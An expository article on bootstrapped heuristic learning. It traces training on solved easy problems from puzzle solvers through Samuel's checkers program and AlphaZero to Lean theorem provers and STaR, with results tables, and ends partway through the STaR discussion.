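# Bootstrapped heuristic learning: training on solved easy problems to solve harder ones

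## Learning from solved problems to solve harder ones

In bootstrapped heuristic learning, a program attempts a batch of problems, a learning algorithm trains it on the ones it solved, and the retrained program attempts harder ones. The method began around 1980 with programs that solve puzzles, and game-playing programs, theorem provers and language models now learn in much the same way. A heuristic here is a quick estimate or preference that identifies promising steps. It can be a formula, a neural network or the reasoning patterns a language model has learned. The method works only if a heuristic learned from easy problems also helps with hard ones.

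### Search, and what a heuristic saves

The sliding-tile puzzle is a standard test case. A square frame holds numbered tiles and one empty position, the blank, and a move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. The 8-puzzle has a 3×3 frame, the 15-puzzle a 4×4 frame and the 24-puzzle a 5×5 frame. One particular scrambled arrangement is an instance. Here is an easy instance of the 8-puzzle, with a dot for the blank:

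```
start      goal
1 4 2      . 1 2
3 5 .      3 4 5
6 7 8      6 7 8
```

A search program treats every arrangement as a state and every legal move as a link between two states, so a solution is a path from the start to the goal. Without guidance, the program can use breadth-first search, which tries every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on. Three moves solve the instance above (5 right, 4 down, 1 right), and only 18 other states lie within three moves of the start, so breadth-first search works fine here.

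Checking every state quickly becomes impractical as the puzzle grows. An n×n sliding-tile puzzle has $(n^2)!/2$ reachable states: 181,440 for the 8-puzzle, about 10 trillion for the 15-puzzle and about 7.8 × 10²⁴ for the 24-puzzle. At a billion states a second, a program would take about three hours to check the 15-puzzle and roughly 250 million years to check the 24-puzzle.

A heuristic lets the program skip most of this. For puzzles it is usually a function h(s) that estimates how many moves separate state s from the goal. The classic formula, Manhattan distance, adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its proper place. In the example, tiles 1, 4 and 5 are each one step out, so h = 3. The formula never overestimates, because one move shifts one tile by one square. A*, the best-known heuristic search algorithm, adds h to the number of moves already made and always continues from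 the state with the lowest total. The total is 1 + 2 = 3 after sliding the 5 right and 1 + 4 = 5 after either of the other two opening moves, so A* doesn't explore those two branches and goes straight to the goal.

Jabbari Arfaee (2010), in *Bootstrap Learning of Heuristic Functions*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, reports that A* with Manhattan distance explores about 625 states on average when solving random instances of the 8-puzzle. A heuristic that other researchers had fitted to data from earlier searches reduced this to 150, with solutions about 1% longer than the shortest possible. Felner, Korf and Hanan (2004) call a more accurate heuristic the most effective way to improve a search algorithm of this kind. Korf and Taylor (1996) observed in *Finding Optimal Solutions to the Twenty-Four Puzzle* that on larger problems, stronger heuristics become both necessary and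 worth the time they take to compute. Even with the best general-purpose heuristic in Jabbari Arfaee's survey, finding a shortest solution to an average 24-puzzle instance took about two days.

Researchers can design better heuristics by hand or derive them from simplified versions of a puzzle. They can also have a program learn a heuristic from examples that each pair a state with its distance from the goal, but this requires solving the examples first.

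### The loop

The bootstrapping loop gets its examples from the solver itself. It has four steps.

1. Attempt. The solver works on a set of instances, usually under a time limit or a fixed number of tries.
2. Check. A test separates the solved instances from the failures.
3. Train. A learning algorithm updates the solver on the solved instances and their solutions.
4. Attempt harder problems. The updated solver takes on instances that defeated the old one, and the cycle repeats.

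The checker is whatever does the sorting in step 2. For a sliding-tile puzzle, it is a trivial comparison with the goal arrangement. For other problems, it may be a proof checker, an answer key, unit tests for code, or a model's own judgement. These checkers differ a great deal in how often they accept wrong solutions, which then become training data.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a solver uses to choose its next step. Any distance estimate h can serve as a simple policy by always moving to the neighbouring state with the lowest h. A language model is also a policy, since it chooses the next word given the words so far. The base model is the language model before the loop begins, and it is the baseline for judging whether the loop taught something new.

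A solver's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. Its pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the pass rate is p, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@100 of about 87%.

A model's average pass rate can rise without any increase in its average pass@100. Suppose a model solves five problems on one try in ten and never solves another five. If training makes it perfect on the first five and does nothing for the rest, its average pass rate rises from 5% to 50%, while its average pass@100 stays at about 50%. The model has become far more reliable, but it still can't solve any problem that was out of its reach before. Disagreements about whether the loop works are often about which of these two measures should count.

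### Holte's paradox

In *Creating Heuristics by Machine Learning*, a lecture on the history of the field, Holte (2013) described a possible "fundamental paradox" that casts doubt on whether this approach can work. If the initial system can already solve arbitrary problems in reasonable time, there is "not much to be gained by learning". If it cannot, it produces solutions only to easy problems, and it is unclear how those could teach it to solve hard ones.

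The claim about strong solvers is the weaker of the two. Holte's own examples are two systems that learned a 15-puzzle heuristic in a single round. Ernandes and Gori (2004) started from an improved Manhattan distance, spent 100 hours solving training instances and 200 hours training a neural network, and got a 500-fold speedup. Samadi, Felner and Schaeffer (2008) started from the best heuristics then known and got a speedup of 8.3. The better starting heuristic did leave less to gain, although the comparison is loose because the systems also differed in other ways, and a 500-fold speedup is still large. The more serious problem is that single-round learning needs a solver good enough to produce the whole training set. Solving 10,000 24-puzzle instances optimally, at two days each, would take about 55 years of machine time.

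Learning from solved problems is harder when the solver is weak, because a program with a poor heuristic and a time limit solves only the instances close to the goal. A heuristic fitted to states ten moves from the goal has had no examples resembling the standard 24-puzzle test instances, which need about 101 moves on average.

The loop moves from easy problems to hard ones in small steps. The first learned heuristic only has to be good enough to solve some instances on which the solver previously ran out of time. Those are a little harder, and their solutions train the next heuristic. This can work because hard instances contain easier ones. Every 30-move solution passes through states 20 and 10 moves from the goal, so a solver with good estimates for the last 20 moves only has to search the first 10 without guidance. The heuristic need not be right everywhere, since search can make up for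 some of its errors.

This resolves the paradox only under certain conditions. Easy and hard instances must share parts, patterns or steps (the easy–hard overlap), and the solver needs instances of intermediate difficulty to progress through. Jabbari Arfaee, Zilles and Holte, whose 2010 conference paper *Bootstrap Learning of Heuristic Functions* made the procedure fully automatic, say that these intermediate instances are necessary but that they have no proof of this. Their program cut the average 15-puzzle search from 132.7 million states to 32,425, though its solutions were 4.5% longer than optimal. A weak solver can therefore improve greatly by training on its own solutions, at least on a puzzle where random scrambling produces instances of every difficulty.

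### Where the idea came from

The idea of a program learning from its own play goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program scored a board position with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces between the two sides. It also looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. When the two scores differed, it adjusted the weights to bring the quick score closer to the look-ahead score, so the quick score gradually came to reflect the results of the slower search. During self-play, one copy, Alpha, kept learning while another, Beta, held its weights fixed for the game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring to get it unstuck. After 8 to 10 hours of machine time, a program trained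 by such methods could play better checkers than its author.

Samuel did set one thing by hand, that having more pieces than the opponent is good. The loop improves a solver at whatever the measure of success rewards. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, the program would learn to play give-away checkers better and better.

Samuel's program had no stock of problems ordered by difficulty. Larry Rendell introduced one, and Holte credits his 1981 doctoral thesis with solving the paradox. Rendell's Penetrance Learning System, as Jabbari Arfaee describes it, began the 15-puzzle with no heuristic. It ran a breadth-first search up to a set limit, such as 1,500 states, grouped the states by simple features, and calculated what share of each group lay on a path to the goal. It then fitted a function to those shares, used the function to guide search on new training instances, and repeated the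 process until the fit settled. It was the first system to solve all 50 instances in a set of random 15-puzzles, though its solutions averaged 113 moves, more than twice the optimum. Rendell also still had to choose the training instances himself, including at least one per round that the current version could solve.

### Four meanings of "harder or different"

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for problems unlike those in training. The term covers at least four quite different situations, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

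- Larger instances. The problem is of the same kind but has more parts or a longer solution. One program from 1998, MICRO-HILLARY, learned useful sequences of moves on small sliding-tile puzzles and went on to solve the 99-puzzle, on a 10×10 frame. Jabbari Arfaee notes that most of the sequences came from the 8-puzzle and the 15-puzzle. The solutions ran to about 3,000 moves.
- New combinations of known skills. A model that has learned to convert units and to work out percentages, always separately, meets a problem that calls for both. Each single skill or step of this sort is a primitive.
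- Problems that need a new method. Swap two tiles of a finished 24-puzzle and ask for a solution. There is none, and no feasible search would establish that. A short argument about odd and even permutations does, but a solver could study millions of solved puzzles without meeting that argument in any of them.
- Another domain. A solver trained on sliding tiles has to deal with Rubik's Cube, or a model trained on mathematics has to answer questions about law.

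The boundary between recombination and a new method is blurry because it depends on which primitives the solver already has. The two can be very hard to tell apart in a language model, whose base version was trained on an enormous amount of text. The puzzle results are clearer. Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues trained a separate heuristic for each puzzle and size, and tested it on random instances of the same puzzle and size. Their solver progressed from instances with short solutions to instances with long ones, which makes this a success of the "larger" kind, with no transfer from one puzzle to another.

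### Why it matters whether the loop generalises

Solutions take a lot of human effort or computing time to produce. Someone has to write out a proof or a worked answer, or a machine has to spend two days on one 24-puzzle. If training on solved problems reliably lets a system solve harder ones, a developer no longer has to get solutions from elsewhere and needs only a source of problems and a trustworthy checker. Each round then turns more unsolved problems into training data, with no obvious limit.

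If the gains do not carry over to harder problems, the loop still makes a solver faster and more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. But the loop then depends on a steady supply of problems at the edge of the solver's competence, which it solves sometimes but not reliably. The solver learns little from problems it always solves, and problems it never solves yield no solutions to train on. For a sliding-tile puzzle, a program can easily generate suitable problems by scrambling the tiles with any number of moves. Theorems can't be scrambled this way, and in mathematics or programming progress would stop wherever the suitable problems ran out.

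## The original method: learning distance estimates for puzzles

Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues called their 2010 procedure Bootstrap. Jabbari Arfaee, Zilles and Holte (2011), in *Learning heuristic functions for large state spaces*, presented an extended version. The procedure is short enough to write out in full:

```
given: a weak heuristic h, a set of unsolved instances,
       a time limit T of 1 second

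repeat
    for each unsolved instance
        search for a solution with h for up to T seconds
        if the search finds one
            for every state s on the solution path
                add (features of s, moves left from s) to the training set
    if the searches solved more than 75 instances
        train a new h on the training set
        drop the solved instances and empty the training set
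    otherwise
        double T
until fewer than 75 instances remain or T exceeds 512 seconds
```

### Inside one round

The search algorithm is IDA*, a variant of A* that needs very little memory. A* stores the states it generates, and on a large puzzle they soon fill a computer's memory. IDA* explores one path at a time and abandons it once the number of moves made so far plus h exceeds a bound. If no path within the bound reaches the goal, IDA* raises the bound and starts again.

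When a search succeeds, the program takes training examples from the whole solution path. A 50-move solution yields about 50 labelled examples without further search, and the training set always includes states near the goal, even in late rounds when every newly solved instance is hard.

The learner is a neural network with only three hidden units. Its input is a short list of features, not the board itself. For the 15-puzzle, these include Manhattan distance, the number of tiles out of place and five values from pattern databases. A pattern database is a table of exact distances for a simplified puzzle, here one where only four tiles have numbers and the rest are interchangeable. The starting heuristic is the largest of the distance estimates among the features. After training, the program uses the larger of the network's output and the starting heuristic. The network mostly learns to combine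 several weak estimates into a better one.

These features matter a lot. In one experiment on the 15-puzzle, Jabbari Arfaee gave the network only the tile positions and trained it on optimal solutions from a state-of-the-art solver, but it failed to produce a useful heuristic. Perfect training labels weren't enough without features that already contained some information about distance, especially near the goal.

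The results below are from a run on 5,000 random 15-puzzle instances. Excess length is how much longer the solutions were than the shortest possible ones.

| Round | Attempted | Solved | Average shortest solution (moves) | Excess length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 857 | 45.8 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4,143 | 3,508 | 53.6 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 635 | 553 | 57.8 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 82 | 77 | 58.3 | 3.4% |

With its starting heuristic, the program solved only the 857 easiest instances within a second each. After training on those, it solved 85% of the instances it had failed to solve, under the same time limit. These were harder, needing about eight more moves on average than the first 857.

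Progress on Rubik's Cube was much less smooth. The starting heuristic solved 2,564 of 5,000 instances in the first round, but the program then had to raise the time limit from 1 second to 16 before it could solve another 75. It solved nearly all of the instances in 15 rounds, by which time the limit was 512 seconds. With a pool of 500 instances, it stalled after two rounds. The last heuristic solved 34 of the 158 remaining instances at the maximum time limit, fewer than the 75 needed to trigger retraining. That threshold is 1.5% of a pool of 5,000 but 15% of a pool of 500, so a small pool can easily run out of instances at the right difficulty.

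### Walking backward from the goal

When the starting heuristic is too weak to solve even 75 of the target instances, the program makes easier ones. It starts from the goal, makes a fixed number of random moves without undoing the previous move, and uses the resulting state as a new instance. Because moves in these puzzles are reversible, a state reached by ten random moves can be solved in at most ten.

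The length of the walks needs some care. If it grows too quickly, the current heuristic can't solve the new instances. If it grows too slowly, the program wastes time on instances that teach it very little. Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues set the step size automatically:

1. Run a breadth-first search backward from the goal for one second, and record every state it reaches.
2. Take a random walk from the goal until it leaves this set, and note how many moves that took. Repeat this 5,000 times.
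3. Average the 5,000 lengths and round down. Call the result L.

The program trains on walks of length L, then 2L, then 3L, and so on. After each length, it checks whether the new heuristic can solve enough of the target instances to start on them directly. The shortest walks end roughly where blind search stops being practical.

Holte's lecture uses the 24-pancake puzzle as an example. The aim is to sort a stack of 24 pancakes by size, and each move flips a pancake and everything above it. There are 24! possible stacks, or about 6 × 10²³. One second of breadth-first search covers every stack within four flips of the goal, and L is 5. The example uses 500 instances for each walk length, while the published experiments used 200.

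| Walk length | Solved in the first round | Solved after retraining | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | – | 0 |
| 10 | 392 | 108 | 0 |
| 15 | 328 | 152 | 20 |
| 20 | 416 | 82 | 2 |

At length 10, the program generated about 148,000 states per solved instance in the first round. After retraining, it generated about 11,000 states per instance to solve the remaining 108, which were slightly harder. Lengthening the walk adds less and less difficulty because a random walk often moves back towards its start. The 416 instances solved first at length 20 were only 14.8 flips from the goal on average.

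After the walks of length 20, the heuristic was strong enough for the 5,000 target instances, which were random stacks. The program solved 175 of them in the first round, then 1,767, 1,692, 781, 370, 136 and 76 in the next six, leaving three unsolved. The shortest solutions averaged 20.0 flips for the first 175 instances and 23.6 for the last 76. The difference matters because each extra flip multiplies the number of possible paths by up to 23.

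Knowledge about the puzzle makes the loop faster. Every stack has a "dual", another stack that takes the same number of flips to sort, because the flips that sort one also sort the other when done in reverse order. In Jabbari Arfaee's thesis, a run on 5,000 instances of the 24-pancake puzzle took 17 rounds and almost 15 hours. When the program also trained on the dual of every example and used the larger of the estimates for a stack and its dual, the run took seven rounds and nine hours. Searches using the final heuristic then generated about 92,000 states per test instance, down from 771,000.

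### Speed, solution length and training time

The results below are for IDA* on separate test instances, using the heuristics from the first and last rounds on the target instances. "States" is the average number of states the search generated per test instance.

| Puzzle and pool size | Training time | States, first round | States, last round | Excess length, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
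| 15-puzzle, 500 | 11 minutes | 422,554 | 32,425 | 1.1% to 4.5% |
| 15-puzzle, 5,000 | 1 h 52 min | 388,728 | 10,104 | 1.2% to 7.7% |
| 24-puzzle, 500 | 2 days | 2.2 billion | 165 million | 5.1% to 6.1% |
| 24-puzzle, 5,000 | 18 days | 1.3 billion | 5.2 million | 5.4% to 9.6% |

On the 24-puzzle, the program needed random walks of eight different lengths before it could start on the 5,000 target instances. Over the next 11 rounds, the average solving time on the test instances fell from 41 minutes to under 10 seconds. The larger pool took about nine times as long to work through as the smaller one. It also contained more hard instances, which kept the loop going for more rounds and produced a heuristic that found solutions faster, but the solutions were longer.

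The program spent most of the eighteen-day run on failed searches, because in every round it tried every remaining instance, including those far too hard for it to solve. Training the network, which has only three hidden units, takes seconds and accounted for almost none of the total.

Whether the training was worthwhile depends on the alternative. An optimal solver takes two days per instance, so the 18 days of training save time overall after about nine instances, if slightly longer solutions are acceptable. But Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues also tested the untrained starting heuristic with BULB, a beam search that saves memory and time by keeping only a limited number of states at each depth. BULB solved the 24-puzzle in 22 seconds on average, with solutions 10.5% longer than optimal. Compared with BULB, the 18 days of training roughly halved the solving time and brought solutions about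 one percentage point closer to optimal length. On Rubik's Cube, the two methods performed about equally well.

Training made a much bigger difference on the 35-pancake puzzle. With the setting that gave the shortest solutions, BULB generated 202 million states and its solutions were 143% longer than optimal. After training that also used duals, IDA* generated 2.7 million states and its solutions were 17.6% longer than optimal.

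Other researchers got better results on the 24-puzzle by starting from much stronger heuristics. One of these systems solved it in 0.7 seconds with solutions only 3.7% longer than optimal, but its designers had to divide the puzzle into parts by hand. Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues aimed for a heuristic almost as good, starting from a much weaker one and without manual work.

The learned heuristic also works for only one goal. If the goal arrangement changes, the program has to learn everything again.

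### Why solutions get longer each round

In every domain tested, the solutions became longer as the rounds went on because the program trains on the lengths of its own solutions, which are not always the shortest possible.

Let d(s) be the true distance from state s to the goal, and let the training label ℓ(s) be the number of moves left from s on the path that the program found. That path can't be shorter than the shortest one, so ℓ(s) ≥ d(s), and any error in a label is an overestimate. A network that fits these labels will tend to overestimate d(s) too.

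Overestimates then lead IDA* to longer paths. Suppose a state has one solution of 20 moves and another of 22. If the heuristic is 3 too high somewhere along the shorter path, the total there reaches 23, and IDA* abandons that path at any lower bound. If the estimates along the longer path are accurate, IDA* finds that path at a bound of 22 and stops. The program records 22 as the distance, and the next heuristic learns from the wrong number. Using the larger of the network's output and the starting heuristic can also only raise an estimate.

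The goal test can't catch any of this. It confirms that a path reaches the goal, and a wasteful path passes just as easily as a short one. (Language models that learn from answers they have marked themselves can have a worse problem, since the answers may simply be wrong.)

If repeated retraining causes the drift, fewer rounds should reduce it. One run in Jabbari Arfaee's thesis fits this prediction. With much stronger pattern databases as features, the program solved all 5,000 of its 15-puzzle instances in the first round. The resulting heuristic gave solutions 0.8% longer than optimal, compared with 7.7% in the ordinary run, and needed slightly fewer states. Better features would improve the solutions anyway, so this run doesn't isolate the effect of fewer rounds.

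Overestimating also makes a search faster, but most of the loop's speedup comes from better guidance, and the longer solutions are a side effect. Jabbari Arfaee compared the learned heuristic with the starting heuristic multiplied by a constant, which inflates the estimates without any learning. On the 24-puzzle, multiplying by 1.5 gave solutions 10.4% longer than optimal, close to the learned heuristic's 9.6%, but the search generated 14.2 billion states, about 2,700 times as many as with the learned heuristic. On the 15-puzzle, the difference was about 30-fold.

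### Solving a single instance

Days of training aren't worthwhile for someone with just one puzzle to solve. Jabbari Arfaee's thesis describes a variant for this case. It drops the pool of target instances and trains only on instances generated by random walks. This removes most of the failed searches, because the walks usually produce instances of about the right difficulty.

The program still has to decide when to stop training. On the 24-puzzle, solving took an average of 278 seconds after ten minutes of training and 38 seconds after 20 minutes. The best stopping point can't be known in advance, so the variant alternates between learning and solving. Each time it learns a new heuristic, it starts another search on the target instance with that heuristic, and it keeps the older searches running in case one is about to finish. In the version that generally worked best, the newest search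 gets half of the solving time, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

With five seconds of learning for every second of solving, the program solved 24-puzzle instances in an average of 15 minutes 50 seconds, including training. The solutions were 6.9% longer than optimal. On the 20-blocks world, where the task is to rearrange 20 blocks into one particular stack, it took just under four hours, compared with two days for the full procedure with 500 instances. Its solutions were 1.2% longer than optimal.

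Rubik's Cube was again the hard case. Holte reports that a version that replaces the heuristic while a single search is running averaged 10 hours 54 minutes. A solver that guarantees the shortest solution took 12 hours 17 minutes, so there was little reason to prefer the learned version. In Jabbari Arfaee's experiments, longer walks soon stopped helping. Learning from walks of length 15 took more than six hours, and it was quicker to keep searching with the heuristic learned from walks of length 10.

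### Predicting solution lengths without solving

*Learning Heuristic Functions Faster by Using Predicted Solution Costs* (Lelis, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues) gives two reasons why the loop is slow. The program wastes time on instances it can't yet solve, and it has to learn from easy instances before hard ones. Both problems come from using search to produce the training labels. The paper's alternative, BiSS-h, estimates the length of each training instance's shortest solution without solving the instance, and trains on that estimate.

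The estimates come from an algorithm called bidirectional stratified sampling (BiSS). It sorts states into types, for example by their heuristic values and those of their neighbours, and explores a small sample of each type, working forward from the start and backward from the goal. When the types on the two frontiers overlap enough, the total number of steps taken from both sides is the predicted solution length. In *Predicting optimal solution costs with bidirectional stratified sampling in regular search spaces*, Lelis, Stern and colleagues (2016) found that for 24-puzzle instances with shortest solutions of 100 moves, the prediction was off by about 3 moves on average, while the heuristic from the bootstrapping loop was off by 8.

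A prediction took about 30 seconds on the 24-puzzle, which is far too slow for a heuristic that a search has to compute for millions of states, but fast enough to label 500 training instances. Most of the instances came from random walks of 1 to 50 moves, and the rest were fully random arrangements.

| Puzzle | Learning time, loop | Learning time, BiSS-h | Excess length, loop | Excess length, BiSS-h |
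|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-puzzle | 11 h 43 min | 17 min | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| 35-pancake | 1 day 11 h | 33 min | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Rubik's Cube | 2 days | 53 min | 4.0% | 11.4% |

(The loop took less time on the 24-puzzle here than the two days reported in the 2010 paper.) On the two puzzles where solution quality stayed about the same, BiSS-h cut the learning time by a factor of 40 or more. This seems to avoid Holte's paradox, since the program can now learn from hard instances it cannot solve.

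On the 20-blocks world, IDA* with a heuristic from BiSS-h solved only 10 of 50 test instances, even with an hour for each. With a heuristic from the bootstrapping loop, the instances took about 23 seconds on average. BiSS's predictions were nearly perfect on this puzzle, so they didn't cause the failures.

Lelis and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time using BiSS to label the training instances from the bootstrapping loop's last round, including the states along its solution paths. This took seven hours and produced a better heuristic than the loop had. With it, IDA* needed 1.4 seconds per instance and found slightly shorter solutions.

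They conclude that the choice of training instances is crucial. This suggests that, besides labels, the loop had been producing a useful collection of states that a solver passes through on the way to the goal. The experiment doesn't fully isolate that effect because, according to Holte's slides, the successful run used 2,933 training instances, far more than the usual 500. The repair also depended on a loop that had already run for 11 days, so it was more useful for explaining the failure than as a practical method.

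BiSS also needs a single known goal state and a way of working backward from it. Sliding-tile puzzles provide both, but planning problems often don't, because their goal may be a condition that many states satisfy.

### What later planners kept and changed

Later researchers kept the cycle of attempting, training and retrying, but changed what the program learns. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis (2021) trained a policy alongside the distance estimate. Each solved instance provides both the number of moves left and the solution's next move as labels for every state on the path.

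The policy gives every possible move a probability, and multiplying these along a path gives the probability of the whole path. In the simplest search of this kind, the program ranks each state by its depth divided by the probability of the path to it, and explores the lowest values first. This comes with a guarantee. The number of states it explores before finding a solution is at most roughly the solution's depth divided by its probability:

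$$N \lesssim \frac{d}{\pi}$$

For a 20-move solution, if the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.8, the whole path has a probability of about 1.2%, and the search explores fewer than 2,000 states. At a probability of 0.5 per move, the limit rises above 20 million states. Small improvements in the policy therefore save a lot of search. The guarantee limits how many states the search explores but doesn't keep solutions short.

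Orseau and Lelis's full algorithm adds a learned heuristic to this ranking. They trained it with the bootstrapping loop on the 24-puzzle and two other kinds of puzzle, and it compared well with A*, greedy search and several other algorithms in the number of problems solved and in search time.

In *Neural Network Heuristic Functions for Classical Planning*, Ferber and colleagues (2022) kept the backward random walks and applied the loop to general planning problems. A general planner gets a formal description of the available actions and the goal for tasks such as stacking blocks or routing deliveries. Their networks take the state itself as input, so nobody has to choose features for each puzzle. They also tested a version that learns to predict how much search a state will need, rather than its distance from the goal.

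Training a separate network for each planning task often gave stronger heuristics than training one network for a whole family of tasks. But LAMA, an established planner that doesn't learn, did better overall, and the bootstrapped networks beat it in only one of the benchmark domains.

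## The same loop in game players, theorem provers and language models

The bootstrapping loop isn't specific to puzzles. Researchers have since applied it to board games, formal proofs and mathematics questions in plain English, and each part of the loop has a counterpart in these areas.

| | Puzzle solver | Game player | Theorem prover | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What training improves | Distance estimate | Policy and position score | Policy and proof-length estimate | Policy |
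| How it attempts a problem | Search over states | Search over moves | Search over proof steps | Many sampled solutions |
| Checker | Goal test | Rules of the game | Proof checker | Answer key or unit tests |
| Where problems come from | Random scrambles | Games against itself | Lists of statements | Lists of questions |

The last column differs most from the puzzle loop. A language model usually writes a whole solution from start to finish, with some randomness in its choice of words, and has no tree of states to explore. Repeated sampling replaces search, and the checker picks out any attempt that succeeds.

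### Search as the teacher

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced a version of the loop called expert iteration. Its fast part, the apprentice, is a neural network that chooses a move immediately. Its slow part, the expert, is a tree search that examines a position at length. Each round has four steps.

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
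2. The expert searches from each position and records how much it favours each move.
3. The program trains a new apprentice to predict the expert's preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's searches in the next round.

They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. Their expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which plays thousands of simulated games from the current position and tries moves more often if they have worked well so far. If 6,000 of 10,000 simulations start with one move and 3,000 with another, the apprentice learns to give those moves probabilities of 60% and 30%. A network trained on these proportions was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the expert's top choice, enough to win about 57% of games between the two.

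The method works only if the search plays better than the network that guides it, as it did on Hex. A trained network playing without search roughly matched the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games. When the same network guided the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. After further rounds, networks playing without search comfortably beat searches from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program with much hand-built knowledge, when both used 10,000 simulations per move.

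Expert iteration on Hex also trains on failures, which the puzzle loop filters out by definition. The expert gives the apprentice a training target for every position, including those from lost games.

AlphaZero, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, applied the same idea with far more computing power. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a network with two outputs: a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the game's result, v. The search uses both. It favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network considers likely, and that have led to good positions. Training then minimises

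$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and **π** is the distribution over moves that the search produced. The first term trains v to predict z, the second trains **p** to match **π**, and the third keeps the network's weights, θ, small. Samuel's checkers program had already trained a quick score to match a deeper look-ahead, but AlphaZero also learns which moves are worth searching.

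AlphaZero started from random play and knew only the rules. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess and shogi, so the result doesn't show that skill at chess transfers to shogi.

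Self-play also supplies its own training problems. The opponent is a copy of the player and so is always about equally strong, which keeps the games at the limit of the player's ability without anyone sorting them by difficulty.

### A theorem prover without an opponent

A theorem prover has no opponent that improves along with it, and there is no obvious way to turn a statement that is too hard into a slightly easier one. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed giving the prover a large set of statements of varied difficulty, without their proofs, and having it prove the ones it could.

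Their prover works in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the goals, which are the statements that remain to be proved, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The policy is a language model with 774 million parameters. Given the current goal, it proposes eight tactics, and Lean runs them and returns the new goals. The model also estimates how long a proof of each goal would be, much as h estimates the distance to the solution of a puzzle, and the search continues from the most promising goal. Each attempt at a theorem is one such search, with up to 512 expansions.

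Before the loop began, the model was trained on text from the web and then on human proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In each round, the prover attempts every statement, and the program adds the successful searches to those from earlier rounds. It then trains the original model again on the human proofs and all the collected searches. Goals that a successful search visited but didn't prove serve as examples of unpromising goals.

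On about 25,000 mathlib theorems, the number of theorems proved rose from 17,390 in the first round to 19,476 in the ninth. The average proof length fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0, whereas solutions in the puzzle experiments grew longer with each round. The prover has two protections against this lengthening that the puzzle program lacked. When it finds several proofs of the same goal, it trains on the length of the shortest one, and its search favours goals that seem to have short proofs.

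Human proofs were available for all of these theorems, so Polu and colleagues also ran a test on generated inequalities and gave the prover no proofs of them. Their generator combines standard results such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. One setting controls the number of layers of combination, from 0 to 6, and another controls how complicated the expressions are. They generated 100 statements for each of 56 pairs of settings, 5,600 in all. To introduce the prover to the task, they gave it proofs of 100 separate, easy inequalities.

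A comparison loop kept sampling proofs but never retrained the model. It proved none of the 800 inequalities at the greatest depth, while the loop with retraining proved six. This is a small success, but it shows that training on solved statements let the model prove some harder ones that it had not proved through repeated attempts alone. The hard inequalities were deeper combinations of the same standard results, so the experiment provides evidence about larger or recombined problems but little evidence about problems that need a new method.

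The last experiment targeted miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems. Mathlib contains very few such exercises, so Polu and colleagues translated 327 into Lean by hand, mostly from two contest-preparation textbooks, and checked that none appeared in the benchmark. The prover solved 100 of them. The table shows its results on separate test problems, according to which statements it had practised on.

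| Practice statements | mathlib, pass@1 | miniF2F validation, pass@1 | miniF2F validation, pass@64 | miniF2F test, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of the loop) | 56.5% | 28.5% | 41.2% | 33.6% |
| mathlib | 63.0% | 31.3% | 44.1% | 35.2% |
| mathlib, inequalities and exercises | 62.9% | 33.6% | 47.3% | 36.6% |

The extra statements helped on competition problems but made almost no difference on mathlib. The prover solved about seven more of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set, and a full run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on a single high-end chip. Polu and colleagues report that the prover still couldn't reliably chain more than two or three non-trivial steps. They also suspected that their hand-made exercises left gaps in difficulty. Later provers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used far larger collections of statements.

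### Fine-tuning on reasoning that reached the right answer

Most questions aren't written in a formal language like Lean. A month after the theorem-proving paper, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to ordinary written reasoning, with only an answer key as the checker. The base model was GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters. The program shows the model a few worked examples, and the model then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. The program keeps the reasoning that ended in a correct answer and fine-tunes the model on it, meaning that it continues the model's training on these examples. The improved model then attempts the questions again. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original base model to avoid overfitting.

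On addition problems with up to five digits, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. At first it had very little to learn from, because its accuracy was less than 1% on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones.

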